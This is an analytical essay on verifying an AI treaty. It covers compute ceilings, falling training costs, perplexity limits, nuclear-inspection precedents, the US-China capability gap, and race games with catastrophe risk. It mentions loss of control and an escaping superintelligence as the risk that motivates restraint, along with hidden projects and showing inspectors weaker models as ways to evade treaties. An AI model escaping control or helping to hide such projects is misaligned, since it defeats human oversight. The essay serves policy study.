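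The reassurance also works only if the legal projects keep advancing. Under the MIRI draft they would stop, so a hidden project would not have to keep up with anyone. Its 4.6 × 10^26 operations would be 460 times the draft's ceiling, and even the 10,000 chips in the most favourable case could reach about 30 times that ceiling. A halt therefore requires a more complete count of chips than a managed slowdown.

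### When the safe threshold falls

Better algorithms would gradually make even a perfect count less useful. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

If the compute needed for a given result kept falling sixfold each year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24, the MIRI draft's ceiling, after about 2.6 years. After another 2.6 years it would need only 10^22, and anyone with 16 H100s could do the work in 18 days without telling an inspector. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, each hundredfold drop would take 4.2 years.

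A halt would probably slow this progress, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training.

Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because it needs no special building. Inspectors might be able to track the technical staff of the top companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The MIRI draft offers one indirect check, a list of approved techniques for every training run large enough to need permission. Finding an unlisted method in the code would give inspectors evidence of forbidden research, but the check would miss anyone who kept a discovery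 for later.

Even willing companies are difficult to assess. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, unusually deep access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might have helped other developers. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. A Chinese inspector would want the same evidence, and Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

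Companies could at least report simpler figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Inspectors could check how a company divides its computing power with the same equipment they used to monitor data centres. That would help them enforce the kind of limit on research computing that Kokotajlo suggests, but they still wouldn't know what the researchers had discovered.

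### Limiting what a model can do

Because the same amount of computing buys more ability each year, some developers would rather limit ability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity shows how uncertain its predictions are. If a model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability p, its perplexity over N pieces is

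exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely options. Stronger models have lower perplexity. "Loss", the term Kaplan prefers, is the logarithm of perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's record on this measure back to GPT-3.5, although this lets competitors see where the company stands. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on developers to agree on limits together (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Each developer would promise not to pass certain limits on loss and other measures until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

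A perplexity limit's main advantage is that it accounts for better algorithms. A more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity, so the developer reaches the limit sooner, and nobody has to revise the limit each year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Developers can also track loss during training, so an inspector could in principle stop a run before it passed the limit.

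Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on ordinary text, so it misses much of the capability that reinforcement learning adds later, such as solving scientific problems and writing code. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, for example by leaving textbooks out of the first stage and adding them afterwards. Finally, a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

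These objections are serious for a promise among companies and more serious for a treaty, because a government could cheat by showing inspectors a weaker model and keeping its best one elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would still have to count the chips and know what they were being used for. Inspectors could use perplexity to detect when a declared model was getting too strong, but it can't replace the other checks.

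### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors already do much of what an AI treaty would require. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether someone has opened a container. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. These methods could work at a data centre with few changes, and their use shows that governments and companies will accept permanent monitoring of sensitive sites.

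Physical evidence would be less useful for checking an AI treaty than a nuclear one. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants and can leave traces for years, whereas AI chips have ordinary uses and an operator can copy a finished model to another country in hours. Inspectors would also have less time. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of enough weapons-usable uranium for a bomb within about a month, but 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, in about three days. Monthly visits would miss a violation that short, so an AI treaty would need automatic monitoring at large sites.

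Nuclear inspection has also missed hidden programmes. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s while it worked on a bomb elsewhere, and governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access. An AI treaty could begin with large data centres and leave research alone, just as the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, governments would have only a few years to find a way to check what the treaty left out.

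## What restraint would cost, and when racing pays

Even if inspectors could catch every violation, a government would want to know what it would give up by holding back. The United States would risk its lead in AI, and China would risk its chance to catch up. Whether those risks are worth taking depends mostly on how dangerous the race is, so people who agree about the size of the US lead can still want opposite policies.

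### How far behind China is

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in April 2026.

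The newest measurements are of hacking ability. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Kimi, a Chinese model from October, and Mythos 5, an American one from June, attack simulated company networks. On the easiest network, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Neither model broke into the hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had.

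| Chinese model | Who chose the tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, hacking only | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | About 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking only | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, hacking only | 4 |

The three figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. On a public set of hard science questions, it scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that CAISI built, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train on the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that, across 17 tests, open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. The US government, which runs CAISI,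 might like to report a wide lead, but CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows again at the next American release. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that only two American models ranked above Kimi K3 when it came out in July 2026, and that Fedasiuk wrote that China had caught up. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

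The gap between US and Chinese AI looks smaller in percentages than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance difference of around 3%, the smallest on record. But a test can't distinguish the leading models when they all score close to full marks. In one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96%.

Most independent measurements are consistent with a gap of four to eight months between American and Chinese models. These measurements compare only released models, so the gap between the best models inside each country's laboratories could be larger or smaller.

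### Chips, export controls and copying

The gap in computing power is much wider. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%, according to Just Security. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours export controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that this could rise to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Triolo told Egypt Independent that Chinese factories also can't make enough chips, partly because of the controls on chip-making equipment.

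Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited capital, as well as export controls, holds Chinese developers back (Chan's written testimony). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Lifting the controls would not have given the two companies the money to match that spending.

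A fivefold gap in computing power can go with a lead of only a few months because algorithms keep improving. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's computing power, and each year the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of k. The follower can then match the leader's current models after

12 × ln R / ln k months.

R is 5.3, the ratio of 74% to 14%. The formula then gives a lag of 11 months if k is six, as Ho and colleagues estimate, or 18 months if k is three, the figure Scher and colleagues use. If tighter controls raised R to 11, as in the estimate Anthropic cites, the lag would be 16 to 26 months, not far from the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. The formula assumes that the follower learns every new method at once, adds no chips, and devotes the same share of its computing to its best models.

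The measured gap is shorter than any of these results, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference. They are adding chips and have excellent engineers, and some also get restricted hardware. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). DeepSeek's V4 report doesn't say which chips it used, though its V3 report did.

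Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude by using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with it, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Even at 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) per exchange, that would be 80 billion tokens, about half of 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Copying on this scale can't replace the first stage of training, but it could help a lot later, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use software.

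Kimi K3 did well on standard tests but poorly on a hacking test. According to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, it never took full control of the target software in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference, because Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few such answers to learn from. But only three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The tests were different, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that Moonshot can improve at hacking without many of Claude's answers.

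US export controls have clearly limited China's computing power, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the deficit as large and growing. The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how good those models would be without them. Fortune (2026) reports that Kimi K3 arrived at least six months before Amodei and many others had expected a Chinese model that good. The gap in hacking ability between US and Chinese models has also narrowed since 2025. The controls have probably helped to keep China from overtaking the United States, but they have not yet given the United States a growing lead.

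### What a pause does to a lead

Suppose the American lead is seven months and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. The effect of a limit then depends on whom it binds and how high it is set.

| Limit | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| The United States stops and China continues | China draws level after 7 months, then goes ahead |
| Neither may pass the current American level | China draws level after 7 months, then stops |
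| Both stop where they are | The lead is permanent |
| Only the United States slows to half speed | China draws level after 14 months |
| Both slow to half speed | China stays behind, and now needs 14 months to cover the same distance |

Under a shared ceiling, the United States would lose its lead even if China complied perfectly. A freeze would protect the lead, but China has little reason to sign one. Negotiators would have to find a compromise, such as a limit that let China close part of the gap.

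The same arithmetic applies to Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies didn't wait, three or four waits would use up a seven-month lead. The loss would be smaller if, as Kokotajlo expects, Chinese companies slowed down too.

### A race between two countries

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates when giving up a lead is worthwhile. Two countries each choose to race or hold. If both hold, each gains 55. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains 20. If both race, either might win, and each gains 60 on average. But if anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case each country loses 1,000 instead of receiving those gains. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter.

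A country that races alone can expect 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. The same calculation gives the other results.

| | The other country holds | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 55 | 20 − 1,020p |
| **Race** | 100 − 1,100p | 60 − 1,060p |

Three comparisons settle what each country should do:

- Both countries prefer an open race to holding together if 60 − 1,060p is more than 55, which means p is below 0.47%.
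- A country whose partner holds does better by racing if 100 − 1,100p is more than 55, which means p is below 4.1%.
- A country whose rival races does better by racing too if 60 − 1,060p is more than 20 − 1,020p, which is true for any p below 100%.

The last result holds even though racing is dangerous, because in this game one racer is enough to create the whole danger. A country that holds back alone faces the same risk as if it had raced, and it gives up the prize.

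Here are the expected results for one country at three levels of risk:

| p | Both hold | It races alone | It holds alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55 | 98.9 | 19.0 | 58.9 |
| 2% | 55 | 78 | −0.4 | 38.8 |
| 10% | 55 | −10 | −82 | −46 |

If both countries put the risk at 0.1%, they have nothing to negotiate. Each prefers to race whatever the other does, and both prefer a race to mutual restraint. Trump, who dismisses the dangers, fits this case. Someone with that belief would see a seven-month lead as an advantage to press and any treaty that reduces it as a mistake.

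Between about 0.5% and 4%, both countries would gain if both held, but each is tempted to cheat, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. At 2%, a country that secretly races while its partner holds gains 23 (78 instead of 55), so a promise without inspections would probably fail. A penalty above 23 would deter cheating if inspectors caught every case, but it would have to exceed 46 if they caught only half. Hidden projects therefore matter most in this range, and a political commitment is least useful.

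Above about 4%, a country no longer wants to cheat on a partner that is holding. It still wants to race if it expects the other to race, so two governments that both dread the outcome could race out of mutual suspicion. How much confidence a country needs depends on the danger. Holding is the better choice if the probability that the other side will hold is more than

40 × (1 − p) / (1,060p − 5).

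That is 79% when p is 5%, 36% when p is 10%, and 15% when p is 20%. Inspections still help, but now they mainly reassure governments that already want to comply.

Both governments have to see the danger, though. Suppose one puts p at 10% and the other at 1%. The less worried government expects to do better by racing whatever its rival does. The more worried one can work this out, so it races too, because it expects −46 if both race and −82 if only its rival does. It would gain more from changing its rival's mind about the danger than from proving its own good faith, which is one reason to value unofficial talks if they can shift beliefs.

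Scher and colleagues, who argue from a 10% chance that superintelligence would be fatal, and Kokotajlo, who thinks loss of control is more likely than not, would both be well above the 4% line. They can agree with Trump's advisers about how far behind China is and still conclude that the lead is worth trading away. Surveys of AI researchers don't give an exact value for p, because they usually ask about the total risk from AI, while p in the game is the extra risk from racing instead of holding. That extra risk is smaller if holding is dangerous too.

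The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. If racing alone were worth 500 instead of 100, because the winner could dominate the world, a country would be tempted to cheat until p reached about 30%. Two people could therefore agree on p and still disagree about a treaty, because one expects lasting dominance and the other expects a few good years for American software companies.

### What published models add

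The game treats the two countries as equals, which they aren't. The best-known race model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets one team be more capable than another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

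Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The rival lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level (or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, the AI is safe with probability 20%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 40%. In this model, then, Anthropic is right that a bigger lead leaves room for caution, and the diplomats are right that countries with less to fear from each other can be more careful.

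The trailing side is harder to restrain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponents' latest moves. The players weren't officials and faced no real disaster, but the result gives reason to doubt that a wide American lead would make Chinese developers more careful.

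Whether racing is worthwhile also depends on who suffers the disaster. In the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers spend more and move more slowly, but only careless ones bear the risk. This assumption fits a faulty product that ruins its maker better than it fits a superintelligence that escapes.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competitors that can each change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable competitor gets ahead of that research. The model is about companies, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. They too find three ranges of risk. When the risk is low, both competitors race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, only restraint can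 last.

This is more hopeful than the simple game, where two countries can stay stuck in a race however dangerous it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who pauses reduces the danger, because safety research gains ground until the follower catches up. If that is right, an American pause would allow about seven months of extra safety research even if China kept going. The simple game also becomes more hopeful if each racer adds a separate risk of p, because a country that holds alone then removes part of the danger. If p is above roughly 4%, each country would do better to hold whatever its rival did. So a great deal depends on whether China racing alone would be as dangerous as both countries racing.

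The models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to inspections, because countries under a treaty would watch each other for years, while Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react afterwards.

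Real countries also have several companies. If five companies raced and each added an independent 2% risk, the total would be 9.6%, well above the 4% line, although each company might think its own 2% too small to justify stopping.

Nobody knows p, either. A country that must choose once can use its average estimate, but a pause gives researchers time to improve that estimate, and a catastrophe can't be undone. Fudenberg and Koh mention an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which competitors can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. The chance to learn strengthens the case for waiting when a few more months of research could change a government's mind, but weakens it when the research needs stronger models than the pause allows.

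Countries can also slow down without stopping. Suppose that p is 2% in a full race, and that a slower race gives each country 58 instead of 60 but halves the risk. Each can then expect about 47, which is less than the 55 from holding but more than the 39 from a full race. Two governments that couldn't verify a complete halt might still do better by agreeing to slow down, if they could verify that.
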